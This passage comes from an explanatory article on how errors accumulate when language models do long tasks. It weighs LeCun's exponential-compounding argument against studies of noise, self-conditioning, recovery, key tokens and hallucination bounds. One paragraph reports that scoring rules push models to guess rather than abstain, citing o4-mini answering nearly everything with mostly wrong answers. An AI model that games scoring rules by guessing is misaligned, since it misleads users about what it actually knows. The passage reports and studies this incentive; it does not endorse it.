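The formula matched the measured accuracy well for nearly every combination of task and model, though it overestimated how well Flash would reverse short lists. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and add them by a fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the formula.

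A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. Many formulas with two adjustable numbers can describe a smooth fall from 100% to zero. On average, $\alpha = 1/2$ fitted as well as $\alpha = 1$, so the data don't show whether the small errors cancel or accumulate. The fitted values of $q$ are also hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens. On the chain of multiplications and additions, $q$ was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both models were choosing among the same possible answers. For Pro on addition by the prescribed method, $q$ was 0.56, which would mean about half a token.

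The changes to the prompts are more informative. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a rule that gives every move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased, so the models didn't fail for lack of a method. The puzzle is also at the centre of a dispute over the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*.

In another experiment, Flash had to rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, which labels every digit with its place. Labels should help if attention confuses similar digits, and the fitted noise rate did fall, from 0.022 to 0.0038. Accuracy in the formula is around 60% when $c = 1/\sqrt{r}$, so the length at which Flash's accuracy fell to that level rose from about 7 digits to about 16. For Pro with the ordinary prompt, that length was about 11 digits. However, the new prompt also made Flash write out more intermediate results, which could account for some of the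 gain.

These experiments don't establish that the errors were sporadic, because the prompts were all different. In the model of Raju and Netrapalli, the context determines the final vector, and randomness in choosing tokens plays no part. If the same context recurred, the vector would cross the threshold again. Such an error can still look sporadic in a model with thinking, because each run produces different thinking and so different irrelevant tokens.

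### A steeper curve

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, studied similar tasks and proposed a different formula. They had models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add integers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models could not use tools. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, typically between 10 and 100 items, and then dropped abruptly. Hou and colleagues describe it with

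$$a(N) = e^{-b\,g^{N-1}N}$$

where $N$ is the length, $b$ is the error rate for a task of one item, and $g$ is the factor by which the error rate rises with each item added. They suggest that the tokens a model has already generated interfere with one another through attention, and they model this with equations that physicists developed for disordered magnets. The idea is related to self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in its context, but the interference in their equations does not require an earlier error.

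To compare the formulas, we assume each gives 63% accuracy at a length of 100. The table also includes the simplest assumption, that every step has the same, independent risk of error.

| Length | Constant risk | Accumulated noise | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0% |

The noise column uses the earlier example. For interference, $g$ is about 1.05, chosen to give 98% accuracy at a length of 50. A constant risk didn't fit either team's data, since accuracy was higher than it predicts on short tasks and then fell faster. The teams disagree about how accuracy changes as tasks get longer still. A few dozen runs at twice the length where accuracy falls to 63% could distinguish an accuracy of 22% from zero. Raju and Netrapalli have published their data, so anyone can fit both formulas to the same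 results.

### Counting until the count is lost

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan reported an even simpler test. They asked models to count a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and lengthened the row until the model could no longer answer reliably. They call this a mechanical benchmark because it requires no knowledge and a program can generate unlimited new questions.

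All of the model variants, more than one hundred, failed at lengths far below their maximum input length. They counted almost perfectly up to some limit, and beyond it their answers were often wildly wrong. Past its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. Changing the letter or the separator moved the limit for several models, sometimes even when the number of tokens barely changed.

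Dai and Fan also examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, whose parameters are public. The model made its first error at 27 items. Until then, the researchers could read the current count from its activity with a simple linear formula, much as others had read the squares of an Othello board. This pattern disappeared when the answers went wrong, so the model had lost the count itself rather than merely choosing the wrong word for it.

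They then copied activity from a run with one number of items into a run with a different number. Copying the activity for all the items changed the answer when they did it in the middle layers, around layer 31 of 62. Copying the activity for only the last token before the answer worked around layer 51. Gemma therefore seems to build up the count across the row and then move it to the place where it writes the answer. The researchers could not reliably fix failed counts by correcting the single number they had been reading, so the model must store the count in a more complicated form.

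Dai and Fan compare this to counting on fingers, with a limited supply of internal states that eventually runs out. A model fails consistently beyond its limit, so these are failures of capability in the sense used here, not sporadic errors. They still matter for long tasks, because doing other work at the same time can lower the limit. GPT-5.4 mini miscounted markers more when it also had to solve a reasoning or coding problem than when it had to keep a second count or read past irrelevant code of the same length.

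Versions of the same models with thinking often used several times as many tokens and gained little or nothing. This is surprising, since a model could in principle number the items one by one. But to do that it has to find the next item each time, and attention can't tell identical items apart by their content. Counting them may therefore be unusually hard, because only their positions distinguish them. The digits that Raju and Netrapalli labelled with their places were easier to tell apart.

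### What a fixed number of layers cannot track

Models may also lose track because some tasks need more successive operations than the network can perform. A transformer sends each token through the same number of layers, however hard the next prediction is. If the model has to answer immediately, this fixed depth limits how many dependent operations it can carry out in sequence.

The flip-flop task is easy in this respect because only the latest write matters. Tracking five cups as someone shuffles them is harder because every move affects the final order. Liu and colleagues describe known solutions for such tasks in which the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the number of moves adds a fixed number of layers. Theorists have also shown that no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length if the network's numbers have limited precision.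 The proof assumes that two classes of circuit, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different.

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) concludes that transformers with fixed precision cannot locate the most recent write, which even flip-flop tasks require. The proof that two layers are enough concerns a different idealised network, so the two results need not conflict. *Unique Hard Attention* also suggests that methods such as ALiBi succeed because they favour recent tokens, which approximates the missing ability.

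Writing intermediate steps lifts the limit on depth. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every move, each prediction requires only one rearrangement, and the number of successive operations can grow with the length of the text. Raju and Netrapalli cite proofs that transformers can compute more functions when they generate intermediate text. The model can still get the wrong result if it retrieves an earlier order of the cups instead of the latest one.

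In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones. According to Raju and Netrapalli, this work suggested that language models lack the expressive power to compute functions composed of simpler ones. A network's expressive power is what it could compute with the best possible parameters.

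Raju and Netrapalli repeated both kinds of task with models that write intermediate text. The models usually solved short problems, and their accuracy declined with length as the noise formula predicts. Limited expressive power is therefore a poor explanation for these errors, since a model that applies a rule correctly thirty times in writing doesn't need extra layers to apply it again. It is still a good explanation for failures on tasks like the shuffling game when a model has to answer without writing anything first. It could also explain some errors in models with thinking, if they skip steps and do too much in a single prediction.

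### Telling the explanations apart

A tester could distinguish the noise explanation from the depth explanation by putting irrelevant text between the figures in a column. The model should make more errors if attention is picking up noise, but not if the problem is a limit on depth, because the number of additions is the same. The tester could also compare flip-flop strings with shuffling games of equal length, allowing no intermediate text. A limit on depth should then affect only the shuffling games.

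Rerunning the model from a saved context, as with the addition slip, would show whether an error came from an unlucky draw or from a fault in the model's calculations. With a fault, the model would rank the wrong token first every time.

With open models, researchers can check whether the correct total or position is still readable from the model's activity when an error occurs. If it is, the model failed to retrieve or use information it still had. If the information has disappeared, as the count did in Gemma, the fault came earlier.

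None of these studies traces a single sporadic error in a full-size model to a misplaced attention weight. Liu and colleagues saw attention fall on the wrong write, but only in small models they had trained themselves. The formulas for larger models describe averages over many prompts. To investigate a slip like the one at the fifty-eighth figure, a researcher could save the context, find the heads that normally retrieve the latest total, and compare their attention weights between failed and correct runs.

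## The argument that errors must compound, premise by premise

Raju and Netrapalli's formula and Hou and colleagues' formula each use two numbers to describe how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The best-known formula uses only one, the chance that a token is wrong. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who helped found Meta's AI research laboratory, uses it to argue that autoregressive models have a problem that training can reduce but never remove.

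### LeCun's formula and what it assumes

A slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, shows all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token follows one branch, and with probability $e$ that branch leads out of the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

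If $e$ is 0.1%, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time. A 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The slide calls autoregressive language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula depends on four premises:

- The risk $e$ is the same at every token.
- One error doesn't make another more or less likely.
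- An answer that has gone wrong never becomes right again.
- The number of tokens that could ruin an answer grows in proportion to its length.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names the first three premises and accepts that the formula follows from them. The fourth is implicit in the exponent, which counts every token. LeCun calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and he states it next to the formula in the version of the slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025).

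### The same algebra supports the opposite conclusion

Sinha and colleagues applied LeCun's assumptions to steps instead of tokens and asked how long a task a model could complete. A step usually takes several tokens. If a step takes ten tokens and each has a 0.1% risk of error, the step goes wrong about 1% of the time.

Let $p$ be the accuracy of each step and $s$ the success rate that the user requires. The longest task the model can do at that rate has $H$ steps, where $p^H = s$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

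$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this is 0.693 divided by 0.01005, or about 69 steps. The table gives approximate lengths for other values.

| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

Reading down the columns gives reason for optimism. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement, but it makes the manageable task ten times as long, and raising it to 99.99% does so again. Sinha and colleagues named their paper after this effect. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% gets this doubling each time, although a test of single steps would show its progress slowing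 down.

A pessimist would read across the rows. A model that is right on 99.99% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 6,931 steps, but a user who needs 99% success can trust it with only 100. At any fixed accuracy below 100%, the chance of success also approaches zero as the task gets longer. This model would complete a task of 100,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Both readings are correct as algebra. They differ over whether error rates can keep falling as fast as the tasks people give models get longer. The formula can't settle that, or show whether real errors fit its premises.

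### Error rates change during a task

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate by having models keep a running sum. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the total and replied with only the new total.

The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models went longer without a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

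In further tests of separate parts of the task, the models looked up words almost perfectly for many turns, and they added pairs of unrelated numbers almost perfectly too. Their accuracy fell gradually when they had to add a given number to their own previous total, and much faster when they also had to look the number up. Greedy decoding produced the same pattern, so random sampling was not the main cause.

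Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The context might have become too long, or the models' earlier mistakes might have led to new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced a model's past answers with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the models did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes includes more mistakes.

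Larger models were more accurate on long tasks but no less affected by earlier errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when every earlier turn was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in those turns rose.

Thinking removed the effect in the models the team tested. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their thinking didn't refer back to those answers. They had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and may weaken its tendency to continue patterns in its context.

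Self-conditioning does not support LeCun's argument, because it begins only after a model has made an error, when the answer is already wrong by the formula's strict standard. The chance of a perfect run depends only on the per-step error rate, the probability that a step is wrong given that the steps before it were right. The relevant experiment is therefore the one with correct histories, which shows that this rate can rise too. Self-conditioning affects how many errors follow the first and whether the model recovers.

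*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that different parts of one task can have very different error rates. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each record had a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

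Serval ran 20 different ledgers on each of two machines and scored counting, processing the current record and recognising duplicates separately. On both machines, the count was right in all 8,000 steps. The first machine got the code or the sum wrong in about 0.4–0.5% of steps throughout, though a moderate rise could have gone undetected. Errors in recognising duplicates became about six times as frequent after step 200, rising from 0.19% to 1.1% per step.

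This increase happened because the step became harder as the ledger grew and there were more old codes to confuse with the new one. The model didn't get worse at the same job, since it missed about as many repeats of recent codes late in the ledger as early on. But some duplicates came 150 or 300 records after the original, and those could appear only late. The model missed 20 of the 80 late duplicates at a distance of 150 records. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards.

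Self-conditioning doesn't fully explain the increase either. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate also rose in the running-sum experiment when the histories were correct.

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) found that newer models became much less accurate as tasks got longer. They gave seven open-weight models lists of records and asked for a simple operation on each record: arithmetic, sorting identifiers, looking up variables or rearranging a table. The models did not use thinking. Input and output together came to about 4,000 tokens for the shortest lists and about 128,000 for the longest. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its share of correct records still fell from 91% to 55%. The average across all seven models fell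 by 62.8% of its original value.

A defender of LeCun can accept all of this, because the argument doesn't really need a constant rate. If step $t$ has its own error rate $e_t$, given that everything before it was right, the chance of a perfect run is

$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t) \approx \exp\!\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t\right)$$

where the approximation holds if every $e_t$ is small. If the rate never falls below some fixed minimum, this product shrinks at least as fast as LeCun's formula with that minimum as $e$. A rising rate makes things worse.

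The best reply is that the error rate depends on the work and the context, and people can change both. Sinha and colleagues removed old turns so that each model saw only the most recent ones, and the models kept the running sum correct for much longer. Removing old turns works for this task because only the latest total matters, but it would ruin duplicate recognition, which needs the whole record.

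The minimum can also be very low. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate text, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. The models in the table used thinking. The table's last column gives the constant error rate that would produce the same result.

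| Model (2025) | Longest list | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

These figures are historical, and the models' makers have since released stronger ones. They still illustrate the optimistic reading. Gemini's equivalent per-step accuracy was 99.81% and GPT-5's was 99.99%, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point, yet GPT-5 could add a list 18 times as long. Only the final sum counted, so a model could still pass after making a mistake in its thinking if it corrected the mistake.

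### Errors come in clusters

The product formula above holds even if the errors aren't independent, because each $e_t$ is conditional on the earlier steps being right. Independence matters when someone measures an average error rate over many runs and uses it as $e$ in $(1-e)^n$.

Assuming that errors are independent gives a badly wrong prediction for the lists of Willette and colleagues. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 55% of records right at the greatest length. If each record had the same independent chance of being right, a document with only 20 records would be error-free about once in 135,000 attempts, and the real documents had hundreds or thousands. Yet the model completed 41 of 240 documents without an error. Its mistakes were concentrated in certain documents, partly because some tasks were much harder than others. It was right on 96% of arithmetic records but only 26% of table entries.

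Errors also cluster within a document. In one version of the test, the records had no numbers, so the model had to keep track of its place. The scoring matched answers to records in order, so if the model skipped one record, every later answer was in the wrong position. Removing the numbers reduced accuracy by about two-thirds in sorting and lookup, and by 16% in arithmetic. The models had lost their place but could still sort, so they often produced correctly sorted lists of the wrong identifiers.

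When errors cluster in certain runs, LeCun's formula underestimates the chance of a run with no errors. Suppose a model's error rate per step is 0.1% in half of its runs and 1.9% in the other half, for instance because some inputs are confusing, so that the average is 1%.

| Length | Every run at 1% | Half at 0.1%, half at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 13% | 42% |
| 2,000 steps | 2 in a billion | 7% |

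Most errors in the bad runs come after an earlier error in the same run, so they don't lower the share of error-free runs any further. Serval found a hint of such a split between good and bad runs in Qwen3-32B. Five of its 20 runs failed within 25 steps and six finished all 400 without an error, whereas only two of the smaller model's 20 runs did either. The difference was not significant after correction for all the comparisons in the study.

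LeCun's defender can still reply that, in the table, the chance of a perfect run keeps falling even in the mixed case, at a rate set by the better runs. After 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 44,000. Clustering can delay the decline for a long time, but it prevents it only if some runs carry no risk.

### Getting back on track

In LeCun's picture, an answer that leaves the tree of correct answers has no path back. This is true only in the narrow sense that the loop never changes tokens already in the context. A model that writes 1,341 and then corrects it to 1,351 before writing the next figure can still finish with the correct total.

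The dispute depends partly on whether this answer counts as correct. If it does, writing 1,341 never took the model out of the tree, and $e$ must mean the chance of an error the model never repairs. The premise of no recovery is then true by definition, but nobody can measure $e$ by counting slips. If the answer counts as wrong, slips are easy to count, but the formula no longer gives the chance that the final total is right.

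A simple model with two states makes recovery explicit. At each step a run is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability $e$. If it is off track, it returns with probability $r$. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the run is on track after $t$ steps. It can be on track after the next step because it was on track and stayed there, or because it was off track and recovered:

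$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t(1-e) + (1-\pi_t)\,r$$

In the long run the probability settles at a value $\pi$ that no longer changes. Replacing both $\pi_{t+1}$ and $\pi_t$ with $\pi$ gives $\pi e = (1-\pi)r$. Runs then leave the track exactly as often as they return to it, and

$$\pi = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, this is 0.2 divided by 0.21, or 95%. The model makes an error about once in every hundred steps on track and needs five steps on average to recover. A run that starts on track has the probability

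$$\pi_t = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^t$$

of being on track after $t$ steps. With the same numbers, it gets close to 95% within about ten steps and stays there, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. If $r$ is zero, the expression becomes $(1-e)^t$, which is LeCun's formula.

Recovery helps when only the final state matters. For example, an agent can break a program halfway through the job as long as the finished version works. But recovery doesn't help when every step has to be right. If an agent pays each invoice as it goes, correcting its notes later doesn't reverse a mistaken payment. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps with no error is still $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, whatever the value of $r$.

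The recovery rate also has to be high enough, and 0.2 is only an illustration. In Serval's ledger, the count had almost no tendency to recover. At one step after the hundredth, Serval replaced the count in the model's reply with a number ten too high and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number.

The count also failed in every run when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. On the second machine, the model then had a 0.71% chance per step of making its first counting error. Without any recovery, about 67% of the counts over 400 steps would be wrong at that rate. The actual share was 63%, so the model rarely recovered from an error.

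But when each message included an outside reminder of the last correct count, all 20 of the altered runs returned to the right number within two steps. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of 15 runs, five never recovered, and four recovered for at least five steps before going wrong again. Serval's program had the right count, which a real system would need some other way to find.

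Asking a model to check its own work gives weaker results. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma 3 models, which wrote out their reasoning, did better at first, but the checks used up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 models with thinking gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes or misjudging their progress. These figures are rough because the step that went wrong is often hard to identify in such tasks.

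LeCun's argument set off a long debate online, mostly about this premise. One critic thought models' written reasoning refuted it outright. A model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

A defender of LeCun granted this but gave a different argument for the same conclusion. A model that learns by imitating human text sees few examples of how to continue after the mistakes peculiar to it, and each small difference from human writing takes it further from anything it has seen. If $D$ is the average difference per token between the model's probabilities and those of human writers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then a human writer is only $\exp(-nD)$ times as likely as the model to produce a typical model text of $n$ tokens. With $D = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that factor is about 1 in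 22,000.

The reply was that improbable text isn't necessarily wrong. Two good accountants would describe the same ledger in different words, and either would be extremely unlikely to write the other's exact report. The calculation measures how closely a model copies human writers, but a reader of the report cares whether each sentence is true.

The concern about unfamiliar mistakes is harder to dismiss. As the same defender noted, human writing contains countless small grammatical slips followed by normal text, so a model can learn to carry on after those. People publish far fewer of their wrong turns in scientific work, so a model that only imitated human writing might not learn to recover from them. But current models also go through reinforcement learning, where they practise on their own output, including their mistakes, and get rewards for ending with the right answer. Sinha and colleagues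 give this training as one of two reasons for the thinking models' steadiness.

Lex Fridman raised a related objection with LeCun, asking whether the truth might pull a model's answers toward it because it is well represented in the training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions that people ask, but that the rest are too varied to cover. His examples were a string of random characters that throws a model off course and a question with a few words switched into another language. In both cases the input triggers the failure, which could ruin a short answer as easily as a long one. These examples support the compounding argument only if a model's own long output becomes as unlike its training data as those inputs are.

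Measurements could show how much models recover from errors in practice. Miranda proposes comparing the two-state model with LeCun's formula on tasks where a program checks each step, such as proofs in the language Lean, but reports no results yet.

### How many steps are critical

The risk of a serious error varies across the tokens in a 1,000-token answer. When a model writes "the new total is 1,351", it is unlikely to go wrong on the word "total", and "sum" would have been just as good, but a wrong digit would make the statement false.

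Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, restate a formula from their earlier work that builds on this idea. It divides the $n$ tokens of an answer into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant parts of the context, and the rest, which are nearly certain once the model has enough context:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They estimate that key tokens make up 5–10% of the total. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 1% and 950 other tokens with an error rate of 0.001%, it will be fully correct 60% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be fully correct about 0.004% of the time.

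This comparison makes the two-rate formula look better than it should, because it also reduces the total amount of error. The average error rate in the example is 0.051% per token, and putting that average into LeCun's formula also gives 60%. For a single answer of known length, it makes almost no difference whether the risk is spread evenly or concentrated in a few tokens.

The disagreement is over how $k$ changes as answers get longer. If key tokens always make up 5% of the text, their number grows in proportion to length, so the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore need the stronger claim that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. The table extends the example to an answer of 100,000 tokens at the same error rates.

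| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 22% |
| With the logarithm of length | 83 | 16% |
| With the square root of length | 500 | 0.2% |
| In proportion to length | 5,000 | Practically never |

Even in the first row, the chance falls from 60% to 22%, because tiny risks at nearly 100,000 tokens add up to a substantial one. Slow growth in $k$ is enough only if the risk at each of the other tokens is extremely small.

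Whether $k$ grows slowly depends on the task. In a long report, later chapters often rely on only a few facts from earlier ones, and a reader can follow them without remembering every sentence. Critics of LeCun pointed this out early on, and it makes slow growth plausible there. But a ledger with twice as many lines needs twice as many additions. In the running sum of Sinha and colleagues, every turn adds one new number, and in the lists of Willette and colleagues, every record needs its own answer. The number of critical steps in these routine procedures grows in direct proportion to length.

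Arbuzov and colleagues concede that where hard decisions multiply with length, "reliability remains hard". They also reviewed studies that others cite as evidence of exponential decline, including *Faith and Fate*. Accuracy in those studies fell mainly with the number of operations or facts in a task, and less with the number of tokens. This is a good reason to measure length in steps, but it doesn't weaken the compounding argument for any task that keeps requiring more steps.

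The 5–10% figure also measures something slightly different from what the argument needs. It counts tokens that depend on distant context, whereas a critical token is one that spoils the result if it is wrong. In the slip at the fifty-eighth figure, the model needed only the previous total and the next number, which could both be close by, so the wrong digit might not have counted as a key token.

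A stronger reply to LeCun is that the task doesn't fix the number of critical steps. Arbuzov and colleagues collect evidence that models' errors fall into a few recurring types, many of which a suitable tool can prevent. If a model writes a short program to add up the column, the computer does all the additions and the model makes only a few important choices, such as which column to read. The number of choices is the same whether the column has fifty-eight figures or a million. This works only for steps that a program can carry out. If the model also has to judge whether two differently spelt names belong to the same supplier, it may have to do so again on every page of the ledger.

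## Whether generating text one token at a time makes errors unavoidable

LeCun blames autoregressive generation for errors in long answers. People who agree often combine three different claims:

- A decoder that gives every token some probability can always pick a wrong one.
- A model that learns from a limited amount of data will always get some things wrong.
- Autoregressive generation causes errors that another design would avoid.

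The claim about decoders follows from arithmetic, so the only open question is how large the probability is. The claim about learning needs a proof whose assumptions hold for the models people use. Only the claim about design is specifically about generating text one token at a time. Supporting it would take an experiment in which two models of the same size, trained on the same data, differ only in how they generate text, and one makes fewer errors on long tasks.

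### A small chance of every wrong token

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that any model giving every text some probability must sometimes produce false text, so the important question is how often it does.

Errors can be very rare even when a model generates text one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right token's score is $g$ points higher than each of the others. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking a wrong token is about $100{,}000 \times e^{-g}$. If $g$ is 20, the decoder picks a wrong token about once in 4,900 tokens, and 87% of 10,000-token answers contain at least one. If $g$ is 30, it picks a wrong token about once in 107 million tokens, and only about one in 10,700 answers of that length contains any.

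Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. If a model gives the right digit a probability of 99.9%, only that digit remains, so the decoder can't draw a wrong one. But if it gives the right digit 60% and a wrong one 35%, both remain, and the decoder picks the wrong one 37% of the time instead of 35%.

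Greedy decoding would always get this second digit right, or always get it wrong if the two percentages were swapped. Neither method changes the scores the model has computed.

In some tasks, random sampling explains very little of the error. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) reports published results in which an autoregressive model solved 13.9% of easy Sudoku puzzles with sampling and 14.6% with greedy decoding.

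### What a model cannot learn from limited data

Language models begin with pretraining, which produces a base model that has learned to predict a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a base model makes errors, even if its training text contains none. The proof compares writing an answer with judging one.

Divide all the plausible texts a model could write into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. The error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that the model writes something in $E$. Now test the model's judgement on a mixture of texts. Half are valid and follow the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked evenly from $E$. The model counts as accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$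 is the share of texts it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of real text that falls among them.

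The proof bounds $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, which is the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model writes an accepted error. The share of valid text rejected is at most $\delta$ more than the probability that the model writes rejected text. Valid texts contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that probability, because each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and rejected errors contribute the rest. The probabilities of writing accepted and rejected errors add up to $\text{err}$, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$.

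If a model misjudges 10% of the test texts and the corrections are tiny, about 20% of what it writes must be wrong. Misjudgements are common when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the singleton rate, $sr$, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once. It builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of things seen once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. With $N$ training examples and at least $m$ wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with 99% probability:

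$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the lower bound on its error rate is 18% with 100 million training examples but only 7.7% with one million.

The bound for arbitrary facts assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. Real training text contains mistakes, but both bounds assume it has none, which makes them conservative. Calibration is the assumption that a developer can change. Pretraining tends to produce it, because a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions by rescaling some of its probabilities. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can undo it. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with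 a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same argument that errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing improves a model's score. In an example from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), o4-mini got slightly more factual questions right than GPT-5-mini by answering nearly all of them, but more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. The paper proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

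The theorem's bound on errors does not depend on generating text one token at a time. The theorem treats a model as a set of probabilities for whole texts, however it produces them, so a calibrated model that filled in its text in some other order would face the same bound. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also speak one word at a time.

The bound also has little bearing on slips in routine work. Addition follows a pattern, so a model can learn to tell correct sums from incorrect ones almost perfectly, and the bound then allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute errors in counting letters to poor models rather than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word in its thinking, counts letters reliably. If the slip at the fifty-eighth figure came from an unlucky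 draw, the option to abstain wouldn't have prevented it, because a model that gives the right digit 99.9% of the time has no reason to abstain.

### Embers of autoregression

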